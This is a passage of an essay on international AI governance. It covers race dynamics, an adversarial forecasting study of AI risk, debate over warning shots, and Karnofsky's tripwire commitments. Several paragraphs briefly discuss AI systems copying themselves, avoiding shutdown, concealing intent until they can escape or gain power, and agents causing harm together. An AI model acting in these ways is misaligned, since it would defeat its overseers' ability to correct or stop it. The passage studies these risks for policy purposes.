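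Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research have the opposite effect. Suppose AI doubles the pace of the leading country's research while its rival's pace stays the same. After seven months, a seven-month lead would have grown to fourteen. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to try to develop more advanced AI first, although faster research would leave people less time to check each new system.

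Evidence that safeguards take away little of a state's advantage works much as the CFC substitutes did. If restraint means a state gives up 5 instead of 7, it gains a net 1 by restraining itself even if its rival does not. But spending on safety can increase the total risk by encouraging states to use immature systems sooner, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of technology races reported by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

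### What would have persuaded the sceptics?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked this question in the spring of 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, by 2100. The typical sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the typical worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

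Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations, especially of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power. The worried group cared more about whether research on controlling AI succeeded. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

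A positive finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate to about 1 per cent. AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused 10 billion dollars in damage would have raised it only to 0.25 per cent, perhaps because the sceptics expected people to react and prevent anything worse.

In the race example, the ranking changes at about a 9 per cent chance of losing control, so a sceptical official whose estimate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent would still want to race. But that threshold depends on how bad the official thinks the loss would be. If losing control is worth −10,000 instead of −100, the threshold drops to about 0.1 per cent, and even the typical sceptic's estimate is just above it. One sceptic similarly said that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy. Governments may therefore not need to agree on the probability if they agree that the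 loss would be enormous.

These answers are now dated. In the intrusion of July 2026, AI agents did real harm together, which is closer to what the sceptics asked for than a theoretical argument. An evaluator's finding that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown would be a different result, however. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a later journal article on the project, stressed the limits of this kind of collaboration.

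### Would a warning shot lead to an agreement?

Many people who want AI limits expect a serious accident to persuade governments where reports and forecasts have not. Chernobyl supports that hope, and the atomic bomb partly supports it. Hatz writes that from 1944 to 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would usually have sounded naive. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. The bomb led governments to discuss international control, but they did not reach an agreement.

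Others think a warning shot would fail or do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They expect alarming behaviour to appear first in weak systems and artificial tests, so that people get used to each step before the next. They also argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not reveal itself with a clumsy attempt, so any disaster people survived would come from a much weaker AI. Companies could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, they might say that the danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they had to build better systems quickly for defence.

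Investigators might also never learn that AI had helped cause an epidemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19, and a terrorist could split his questions among several accounts or run a model on his own computer. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would be easier to link to AI, but the victim would probably blame the state or gang that ordered it and spend more on AI for defence.

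In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warnings as roughly "a collective shrug". That description is too strong for companies after OpenAI's pauses in 2026, though it still fits most of what governments have done. Their claim that a truly dangerous AI would give no warning is harder to judge. It holds only if AI systems do not try to escape or gain power until they can succeed, but a system that misjudged its abilities might try too early.

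A third group thinks the outcome depends on which institutions exist before the disaster. AI has no body with the expertise and standing that the IAEA had when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes that could audit developers and pause their work if the risk was unacceptable.

Preparation makes a useful response more likely, but it was not enough after Fukushima. The Baruch Plan suggests that the weaker rival must also not see the agreement as a way to keep it behind. If American models are seven months ahead, China would probably see a treaty freezing both countries at their current levels that way. Hatz cites an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained by keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

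Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to prepare for a shock. They point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks of September 2001, then used the attacks to justify it. A prepared group can evidently use a shock to advance even a policy that has little to do with what caused the shock.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments could decide in advance what a result would oblige them to do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes this as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place. He thinks a good tripwire is a capability that might appear fairly soon, can be tested, and has a believable route to harm, with potential damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more. The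 protections against it should also take time to prepare.

His six candidates are:

- guiding a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a state with moderate resources to make far worse weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect;
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyberattacks;
- finding or exploiting serious new software flaws much faster;
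- automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

For each tripwire, Karnofsky wants a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For the first tripwire, evaluators might have an AI guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. They could use cheaper tests most of the time, since a model that failed those would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous can also be evidence that it is powerful. Triggers help with this problem because governments would agree to them before knowing whose model will reach the capability first. The country that reaches it would then have the most to lose by stopping. Governments would also agree beforehand on what a test result means, which makes it harder to present an alarming one as a reason to race.

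The ozone treaty's regular reviews were similar, since governments agreed to them before they knew what the expert panels would find. But governments did not promise a particular cut in response to a particular measurement, as Karnofsky's tripwires would require. Leaving the response open would suit AI agreements too, because tests improve quickly and a fixed trigger could soon be out of date. Scholefield and colleagues report that proposed treaties would limit the computing power used to train a model and revise the limit regularly, every year in one proposal. Some researchers want revisions every few months.

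The experience of companies shows the weakness of adopting tripwires unilaterally. Anthropic, one of the three companies whose frameworks Karnofsky described, once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A state that made such a promise alone would face the same competitive pressure. A joint trigger would remove some of that pressure, but only if each side could check that the other had run the tests honestly.

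Evaluators cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, other researchers want developers to prove that it is safe, which would make uncertainty about a model's safety a reason for restraint.

A treaty also needs a way to end its limits, or governments that expect great benefits from AI may refuse to join. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including those on nuclear weapons, climate and ozone, set a condition that would end the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A condition for loosening the limits is hard to write because the most accurate measure of safety would be difficult to verify, and companies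 would work to pass whatever test the treaty named, even if their systems were no safer. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre.
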